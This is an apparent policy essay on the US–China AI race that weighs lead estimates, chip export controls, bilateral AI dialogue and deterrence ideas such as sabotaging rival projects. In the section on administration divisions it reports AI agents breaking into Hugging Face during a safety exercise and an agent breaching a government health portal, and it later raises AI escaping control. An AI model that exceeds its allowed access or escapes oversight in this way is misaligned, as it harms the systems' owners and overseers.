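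All these estimates also rely on models that outsiders can test. A company may use a better model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Chinese companies may train their models to score highly on well-known benchmarks, or train them on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. A distilled model can score well even if its developers could not have reached that level alone. But a country that can copy the leader quickly does not need to be able to lead.

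### Chinese models and open models

People also often confuse how far open models lag behind closed ones with how far China lags behind the United States. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. The two comparisons overlap because most leading Chinese models are open, while most of the best American ones are closed.

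The lag for open models is still different from the lag for Chinese models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, less than half its later estimate for Chinese models. One reason is that American companies also publish open models. Meta's Llama models were among the best open ones in 2023 and 2024, when Chinese models were further behind, so they shortened the open lag but not the Chinese lag.

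The difference would matter if Washington ever had to decide whether it could accept near-parity. If a Chinese company kept its best model private, the open lag might grow to a year while China was only two months behind. If an American company published a model close to the frontier, the open lag would almost disappear and Chinese companies could use the model, but they would not have become better at building one. The Chinese lag is therefore the better measure for rivalry between governments, while the open lag matters more for misuse by criminals or terrorists, who can download an open model from any country.

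### Computing power

The American lead looks largest in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's known AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. The paper also estimated that its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and China has good reason to hide some of its machines.

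To compare this with a lag in months, one has to know how fast the leaders' use of computing power grows. If it grows by a factor of *k* each year, a country with one-fifth as much is behind by

log 5 / log *k* years

That comes to about 14 months if *k* is four and exactly a year if it is five. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing roughly four to five times a year. Both figures are longer than Epoch's average of seven months. The difference may mean that Chinese developers get more out of each chip, learn quickly from American work, or concentrate more of their computing power on a few leading models.

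The location of chips is also a poor guide to who uses them. If a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia, a count by location attributes that computing power to Malaysia. The Commerce Department tried to stop this with its rule of 16 November, so officials evidently thought it was happening on a significant scale.

The most recent of these estimates dates from January 2026, so they are better evidence of how the lead changed over three years than of its size in November. In those three years the lead shrank sharply on the older benchmarks, stayed at several months on Epoch's index, and remained large in computing power. Trump's and McGuire's descriptions are both compatible with this if Trump was thinking about chips and McGuire about models.

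### Divisions in the administration

Trump's cabinet is divided over how much of this lead to protect. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, favours selling American chips to China. Bessent takes a harder line and has complained that Lutnick's department was slow to restrict some of Nvidia's sales. Trump has acknowledged both positions. According to HeadTopics, he put off tougher limits before the November summit and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there".

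Bessent's case for staying ahead is partly about defence. He told CNBC that foreign AI models, most of them Chinese, were multiplying rapidly, that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models, and that the best protection was for American companies to stay at the frontier. He has a point, because a defender with better AI may find and repair weaknesses before an attacker can use them. But he was wrong to blame Chinese models for every attack. Earlier that year, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A larger American lead would not have prevented either incident, and it might make similar ones more dangerous.

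Lutnick had an ally in Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia has a financial reason to want sales to China, but its supporters also argue that Washington keeps some influence over Chinese companies as long as they depend on American chips. Cutting them off, they say, would force them to build an industry that could one day compete with Nvidia everywhere. Trump repeated this argument when he warned that China would make its own chips. Supporters of controls reply that China is trying to build that industry anyway, and that every chip Nvidia sells to China in the meantime narrows the American lead in AI.

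In November Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the allegation of spying groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. Nvidia had reinstated him by 25 November, according to a headline in Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). Lutnick and Trump still faced criticism for their ties to him, which made it harder for either to argue for more chip sales.

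### Congress, the companies and the race

Members of both parties in Congress want tighter export controls than Trump does. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill with a measure backed by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The measure would have required chip makers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final law. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block AI chip exports much as it can block arms sales.

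These members would probably lead the resistance to any president who accepted near-parity, as Senator Jackson did after the 1972 arms agreement. The number of chips sold would give them a simple measure, and they could present each sale as a gift to Beijing. The Democrats' victories in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, reported in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), also gave them a reason to portray Trump as soft on China.

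Other politicians want to slow AI down at home. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called in November for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, by which she meant systems far more capable than people. She was responding to a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Wang as saying it is "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a system a thousand times smarter than them. He urged AI researchers to leave their "default path". He did not call for a pause, and his company was still competing to build such systems, but his position makes it hard for politicians to dismiss his warning as ignorance of the technology.

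Voters have also become less friendly to the industry. In the November elections, people in both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. After a series of technology failures, Trump replaced the White House's cyber director. Public anxiety may help a president who wants to slow down, but it doesn't mean voters would accept China catching up. They could easily want both fewer data centres in their own towns and a larger lead over China.

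A president who accepted near-parity could therefore seek support from two groups. Nvidia and other chip sellers could accept a smaller lead because they would gain a larger market. People who want to pace development could accept it because a slower American effort would be safer. But the two groups would want different policies, unlike Safeguard's opponents in 1969, who at least agreed on which programme to stop. Most people who want to pace development would not want more advanced chips in more countries, and chip makers would lose money from a pause.

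Some analysts reject the idea of a single race. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained lasting power in past industrial revolutions more by spreading new technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. By this standard, a seven-month lead in the best model matters less than how many factories, hospitals and offices use AI well. The Chinese government has put much of its effort into spreading AI in this way. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of 70 percent use of certain AI applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

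In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence and warns that American talk of a race could start one. His argument is weaker if Chinese companies are racing without much direction from the state, or if Beijing has kept its intentions secret. Ding's argument is weaker if the best AI systems soon begin to speed up their own improvement, since being first might then bring advantages that earlier inventions did not. But if either is right, the United States would lose less by accepting near-parity in models than its leaders suggest.

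### How Chinese officials and scholars describe American aims

Chinese leaders have described American technology policy as an attempt to contain China. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China had its own reasons for proposing it, since it would gain influence over rules that the United States wanted to set.

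Official language was milder in late 2026, while the two governments were holding summits. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said talks about AI were part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also wanted the United Nations to be the main place for governing AI. In nuclear arms control, "strategic stability" usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Guo used the term for the whole relationship, including trade, so it would be a mistake to read it as an offer of parity in AI.

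Chinese scholars in the state-run press direct their criticism at particular American policies. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, described the November chip rule as a new source of friction and said Washington had to deal with negative factors it had introduced itself. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more positive and thought the Republican election losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Both spoke on the day of the summit to Global Times, a state newspaper, for *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and neither was likely to contradict the official line.

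### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argued such talks would give Washington useful information about Chinese advances and weaknesses. By 24 September officials had held a first session as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

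At that week's summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. China called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that wording. Both governments said the next exchange would take place in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

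The incident channel would work only if each government knew what had happened in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and find technical staff to handle the reports. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would see an attack from the United States, and without a reporting rule Washington might not know enough to explain it.

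In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He said there should be "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, before the deadline. It is less clear whether the dialogue itself took place. Public accounts of the summit describe an hour-long conversation between the leaders that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, but do not mention a separate session on testing methods.

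The talks also produced little. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA points out that no written statement afterwards included this. It would go further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the earlier agreement was published, and it covered a decision that is easy to identify. Neither government has said what makes a military action "major", or whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation in five seconds counts as involved. Trump gave no details of his "joint guardrails" either.

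McGuire thought the limited September agreement might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. Nixon, by contrast, entered arms talks after his advisers told him the nuclear lead was gone for good. If Chan is right, Trump is talking to Beijing because he believes the AI lead is safe, and a Chinese model that matched the best American one could lead Trump, the dialogue's main supporter in Washington, to withdraw his support.

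## What a sufficiency standard for AI would have to say

The United States has no standard for how large an AI lead it needs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, writes that she asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody seemed to have a clear answer, and Qian concluded from American policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading American AI company Anthropic, has called for a lead "as large as possible", nearly the same words Sullivan used in 2022.

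In NSDM 16, Nixon avoided this problem by describing what American forces had to do. Rewritten for AI, his four criteria might read:

1. The United States can withstand a rival's use of advanced AI, or answer it severely enough to deter it.
2. Neither country has a reason to act early out of fear of the other's AI.
3. The United States would not be at a decisive disadvantage in a conflict.
4. Small attacks and accidents involving AI do little damage.

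Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, comes close to proposing such a standard in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Under what he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare American society to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr doesn't say how far behind would be decisive.

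### Withstanding an attack or answering it

American nuclear forces probably meet much of the first criterion already. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI that can do most of what people can, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. The attacker could not rehearse against the real target, and the defender could use decoys and keep its command system off outside networks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks dozens of warheads might survive an attack planned by an early superintelligence.

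If they are right, neither the United States nor China could safely invade the other, however good its AI was. But nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia-class missile submarine. Builders started the first one in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and the Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI tripled the speed of military research, then in those 11 years an adversary could do what would now take 33 years of research into finding and sinking the submarine.

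Nuclear weapons are also a poor answer to smaller attacks. No president would fire a nuclear missile because China had stolen an AI model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends an American strategy for deterring theft, sabotage and coercion with responses such as economic sanctions. The strategy would include a detailed, largely secret policy for officials and a shorter, deliberately less specific one for the public. Nixon ended up with much the same arrangement when he kept his criteria secret and spoke publicly of sufficiency.

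In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. Their strategy, inspired by the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, is for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It would neither win the race to AGI nor slow it down.

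Officials could test this criterion by having specialists use the best available AI to attack copies of the power grid and military networks, then recording how much kept working and how long repairs took. The results would soon be out of date, because next year's models might expose weaknesses that this year's missed. McNamara's analysts, by contrast, knew roughly what a one-megaton warhead would do to a factory.

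### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), would stop a rival before it had a superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expected great powers to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid to dominate through AI. An attacker might begin by secretly damaging a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no government would attempt such a project.

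Despite its name, MAIM is more like counterforce than a second strike, because the sabotage would come before any attack. Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that it is a form of preemption and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They think it unfair to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Their defence is reasonable, but it also means that MAIM would leave the United States with no way to respond to a rival that had already built a superintelligence.

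The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, compared the proposal with seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the proposal's main weakness in the red line, the action that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. But AI already helps researchers and could gradually take over more of their work, with no obvious moment for a foreign government to act. Engineers can also make a model more capable after training, so foreign spies who watched only the training could miss the change.

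Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise red line. The United States has hinted that it might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. They also cite projections in which automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. But a power cut caused by a cyberattack is easy to notice, whereas a company where AI does 90 percent of the research may look the same from outside as one where it does 70 percent.

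Critics also doubt that sabotage would work well enough. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-author answer that big data centres give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that the chip industry depends on fragile supply chains.

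Sabotage could matter even if it only caused delays. Suppose China trails by seven months and its sabotage costs American companies four months of progress every year. If China's own work is unaffected, it will catch up in 21 months. If the United States does the same to China, both slow down and the American lead stays at seven months. MIRI reports that in war games, both sides often slow each other's projects without stopping them. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives a reason both might do it anyway. In a game played once, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does.

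Security poses a harder problem. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could damage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but warns that if developers became hard to hack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. The ABM Treaty similarly left both countries open to retaliation, but it did not help Moscow steal American missiles. If China can sabotage a data centre, it may also be able to steal from it.

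Mazarr fears that both governments would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and start a war over a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja think any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that talks, warnings and inspections under MAIM would reduce it. They have a point that the race itself creates the fear. But once generals have prepared an attack on Chinese data centres, they can offer a frightened president an option they would otherwise lack.

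Delaney tried to put numbers on the argument. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he thought there was a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

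These are one researcher's guesses, but the researcher was quite sympathetic to each step and still arrived at only a one-in-four chance that MAIM would slow the race. American officials could hardly have the "high confidence" in MAIM that NSDM 16 required for a second strike.

### Leaving neither side a reason to act early

NSDM 16 covered only Soviet incentives to strike first. An AI standard would have to cover both countries, because either might act early to stop the other from getting ahead. In a simple model, let *p* be the chance, as one country's leaders see it, that their rival will soon be able to dominate them with AI, and *L* what they would lose. Let *q* be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *C* the cost of attacking. They have a reason to attack when

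p × q × L > C

If *L* is 100, *C* is 15, *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.5, the left side is 20, so they attack. Halving either probability makes it 10, and they wait.

Karl Mueller, in an essay that Mitre and colleagues also published, discusses three ways to prevent such attacks. Protecting or hiding data centres lowers *q*. Threatening retaliation raises *C*, though the threat is weak if the victim cannot tell who attacked. Reassuring the rival lowers *p*. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so they might attack out of fear of a capability that does not exist.

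*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) covers reassurance most fully. One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. Others are to use hardware that limits what an AI can do and to change the rules for its use inside government. Delaney doubts that anything the United States did in advance could bind it once it had overwhelming power, since nobody could then enforce the promise. The objection is serious, but it applies less to a modest lead, because China could still retaliate if Washington broke its word.

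*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) compares the fear of falling behind with the fear of an AI catastrophe. Both sides race when their leaders fear a rival's victory more, even if they think the race will probably end in disaster, and both prefer to pause when they fear catastrophe enough. In intermediate cases, both would rather pause together than race, but each worries that the other will cheat. Better monitoring could help in those cases, but it would do little where governments prefer to race.

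To tell whether a country met this criterion, officials would have to know what foreign leaders believed. American officials judged such things badly in 1961, when they could not even agree on how many missiles the Soviets had. For now the fear seems limited. Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not expect a sudden and profound disadvantage, and that American leaders think they are ahead and can stay there. Both beliefs could change quickly if one country's models made an unexpected jump.

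### Deciding how far behind is too far

The third criterion would allow the United States to be equal to China or slightly behind. It is the lowest standard that would still avoid defeat, and the hardest to define. Most of Mazarr's proposal would still apply if American models fell a month behind Chinese ones, but he wants continued investment to prevent a significant gap.

Military planners could use war games to find out how big a gap is significant, which a benchmark score wouldn't settle. One side would use AI that was three, six or twelve months older, and the planners would look for the lag at which it began to lose. They should also vary how quickly each side puts its models to use. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Chinese models trail by seven months, but American forces take 24 months to adopt a new model and Chinese forces take 12. The Americans would be fighting with 24-month-old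 models and the Chinese with the equivalent of 19-month-old American models, so China would be five months ahead in the AI its forces were using.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is sceptical that AGI would bring easy victories, because armies adapt to each other and the problems that make decisive victories rare between great powers would remain. The first country to have AGI would therefore gain less than many people expect, and both it and its rival would have less reason to hurry or strike early. This is a good argument about battlefields, but it is less reassuring about what an AI could do before a war began, by stealing secrets or finding weaknesses in networks.

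### Protection against small attacks and accidents

The last criterion was a minor part of NSDM 16, but it might be the most urgent one for AI. Fearon thinks AGI would threaten national security less through war between great powers than by helping individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons and spread subversion. Mazarr expects a long series of dangerous uses and accidents. Most of these would not come from a rival government, so a larger lead over China would offer little protection against them.

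Governments could measure some of this directly. They could time how quickly hospitals and power companies repaired a known weakness, or how long they took to restore service after a simulated attack. As with missile defence, the harder question is how much risk to accept. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year to cause a disaster with AI, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success. If they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

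1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Defences that made each attempt ten times less likely to succeed would cut this to about 10 percent. But if cheaper and better models then led to ten times as many attempts, it would go back to 63 percent, so a government could keep improving its defences without becoming any safer.

Meeting this criterion, unlike its predecessor, would not threaten other countries. A missile defence that protected American cities could frighten Moscow, but hospitals that can work without their computers would not. Meeting the criterion could also help the United States compete. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats competition in AI as partly a marathon, in which a country's result is the benefits it gets from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that came second in the sprint to advanced AI could overtake the leader if it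 coped better with what went wrong.

### An AI lead may not lose its value

Nixon could accept parity because once enough American weapons could survive an attack and destroy Soviet cities, extra warheads would mostly have hit targets already destroyed. A small lead in AI, by contrast, could grow into a larger one if AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

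If AI progress speeds up, a country that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a country four months behind is 5 points behind. If the pace tripled, for example, the gap would grow to 15 points, and the follower would have to cut its lag to 40 days to stay within 5 points.

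The effect would be stronger if each improvement sped up the next by more than the last one had. Suppose that capability grows in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of months left before progress would, in theory, become infinitely fast. A follower *L* months behind would then face a leader whose capability was

(m + L) / m

times its own. With a four-month lag, the leader is a third more capable when 12 months remain, twice as capable when four remain, and five times as capable with one month to go. Real progress would run into shortages of chips, electricity and time for experiments well before the end. But the follower could be in serious trouble by then.

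*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to make a related argument. Suppose a nuclear first strike would disarm the enemy with probability π, and failure would cost the attacker *D*. Leaving aside the cost of the operation itself, attacking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

(1 − π) × D / π

If *D*, the loss from a failed attack, is 100, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 100 at even odds of success, or 900 at a one in ten chance. A reliable second strike pushes the required prize towards infinity, so neither side attacks. In the paper's AGI race, there is no second strike because the winner dominates the loser in every field. Each side therefore has a strong reason to race, even though an uncontrolled AI would ruin both.

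That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of total dominance. If Fearon is right, the loser would still have its nuclear weapons and the winner would still have to fear them. Mazarr also expects progress towards superintelligence to be gradual and uneven, with no single moment when one country pulls away. In biology, for example, scientists would still have to test an AI's discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. Meanwhile, the follower might copy or steal much of what the leader had found.

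Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. Those companies are trying hard to automate their research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

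Automation has not yet produced a clear jump in the pace of progress. Epoch AI estimated that its index rose 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, close to its earlier estimate of 15. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, was about on trend. An index of released models would be slow to show a change inside the companies, so these figures can't rule out an acceleration that has just begun. But they suggest that the pace had not come close to tripling by September.

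### Companies, customers, thieves and inspectors

Nixon could decide how many missiles to build because the government bought all of them. American companies build the leading AI models. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the volume on the AGI race, notes that the companies' timetables and incentives can differ from the government's. An American promise to accept near-parity would mean little unless Congress gave officials the power to enforce it. A company could also alarm Beijing by starting a project that the White House had not ordered.

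A country can give up warheads without harming its hospitals or factories. But AI is a general-purpose technology, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out, so restraint would have an economic cost. However, the country that leads in developing AI models does not necessarily lead in using them. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption. A president could stop trying to win one of these races and still want to win the others.

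A country can also lose its lead in AI when its technology reaches rivals. An AI developer can copy much of a rival model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the rival's answers. The Soviet Union had no comparable way to copy Minuteman missiles. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that Washington has accused half a dozen Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model almost as good as its leading American rivals, a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. China disputes the accusations. An American company could also legally give the lead away by publishing a model's weights, which no treaty could recall.

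Verification would be much harder as well. The United States could count Soviet silos by satellite, but AI has no equally visible measure of strength. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Mitre and colleagues, place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are so closely connected, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to look into both countries' military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets.

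Governments could instead count chips and data centres. MIRI suggests putting the red line at chip production or large concentrations of computing power, partly because these are easier to monitor. But the 1972 limits on missile launchers missed much of the growth in American forces, and a limit on chips would have the same weakness. If better software let engineers train equally good models with half the computing power, a country could double its effective capacity without installing more chips.

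### The case for keeping the largest possible lead

People who want the largest possible lead can argue that having too small a lead is much worse than having too large a one. An unnecessarily large lead would waste money and lose American companies some sales to China. But if the lead turned out to be too small just as AI began to improve itself quickly, the United States might never be able to catch up. Packard expected each new American advantage to last only until Moscow responded, but in AI a response that came a few months late could fail.

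The United States may also be able to keep its lead in AI, whereas it could not keep its nuclear lead in 1969. China lacks enough advanced chips and memory, and Qian, who does not advocate racing, considers this shortage the main limit on its computing power. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use the extra power for AI without better chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. A determined policy of denial might therefore hold China back for years, even with some smuggling.

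A lead could also make AI safer. Qian quotes Amodei as arguing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. With a seven-month lead, they could spend four months testing a dangerous model and still be three months ahead, but if the lead were two months, the same tests would put them behind. On this argument, a president who worries about accidents has as much reason to want a lead as one who worries about China.

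Nobody can guarantee that the existing nuclear deterrent will hold. If AI makes it possible to track submarines or disrupt command systems, the United States would want to discover this first and have time to fix the problem. A larger lead would also leave it some margin if a rival stole its AI technology.

### The case for accepting near-parity

The case for near-parity begins with the same nuclear weapons. If they can survive, neither China nor the United States can conquer the other with slightly better AI. A few months' lead then brings useful commercial and military advantages, but it doesn't decide which country survives.

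If Washington spent heavily on a lead large enough to threaten China's survival, it could also make sabotage or war more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected great powers to act against a large disadvantage before it became permanent. An October 2026 commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, predicted a milder reaction, in which American restrictions would lead China to build up its own technology and Washington would treat the result as a new threat. The newspaper has an interest in discouraging restrictions, but officials in the Nixon administration reached much the same conclusion about a larger nuclear force.

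Trying to stay far ahead could also cause the accidents that a lead is supposed to prevent. Miles Brundage, an AI policy specialist who contributed to Mitre and colleagues' volume, argues that fierce competition encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. If an American system escaped control, Americans would be among its victims. The safety argument for a lead also assumes that the leader will eventually give up some of it to make AI safer. Qian warns that "get ahead first" can become a permanent reason not to regulate, because fear of China doesn't disappear when American models score better.

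In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis questions the idea of a single decisive race. He accepts that the competition is real, but thinks a strategy built on an incomplete picture of it could do more harm than the threat it was meant to counter. If the two countries were nearly equal in AI, the United States could put more effort into using AI well and protecting itself from accidents, which would help it whoever had the best model.

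Near-parity might also make an agreement possible, because China has little reason to sign a treaty that keeps it permanently behind. A seven-month lead lets American developers slow down by themselves for at most seven months, but a joint slowdown that both governments could verify could last longer.

### When each aim would be right

The largest possible lead would be the right aim if four conditions all held. AI would have to improve itself fast enough to turn a lead of months into a decisive advantage. China would have to be unable to copy or steal the results in time. The United States would have to keep control of its own systems, and it would have to get through the period of greatest Chinese fear without provoking an attack. If each condition had a 60 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 13 percent. That could still justify the attempt if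 falling behind meant permanent subjugation, but the decision would also have to account for the added risk of war and accidents.

Near-parity would be right if progress stayed gradual, second-strike forces remained secure and both countries could keep up by copying each other. It would also require a way to notice a sudden change. If AI began to improve itself quickly and nobody could control it, neither aim would help much, and both countries would do better to stop together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that the effects on international relations are very hard to predict, because both the technology and people's reactions to it are uncertain.

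A standard could allow for this uncertainty by limiting the gap in capability rather than in months. Suppose the United States decided that it could safely be up to 10 points behind on Epoch's index. It could then accept an eight-month lag if scores were rising by 15 points a year, but only an 80-day lag if they were rising by 45.
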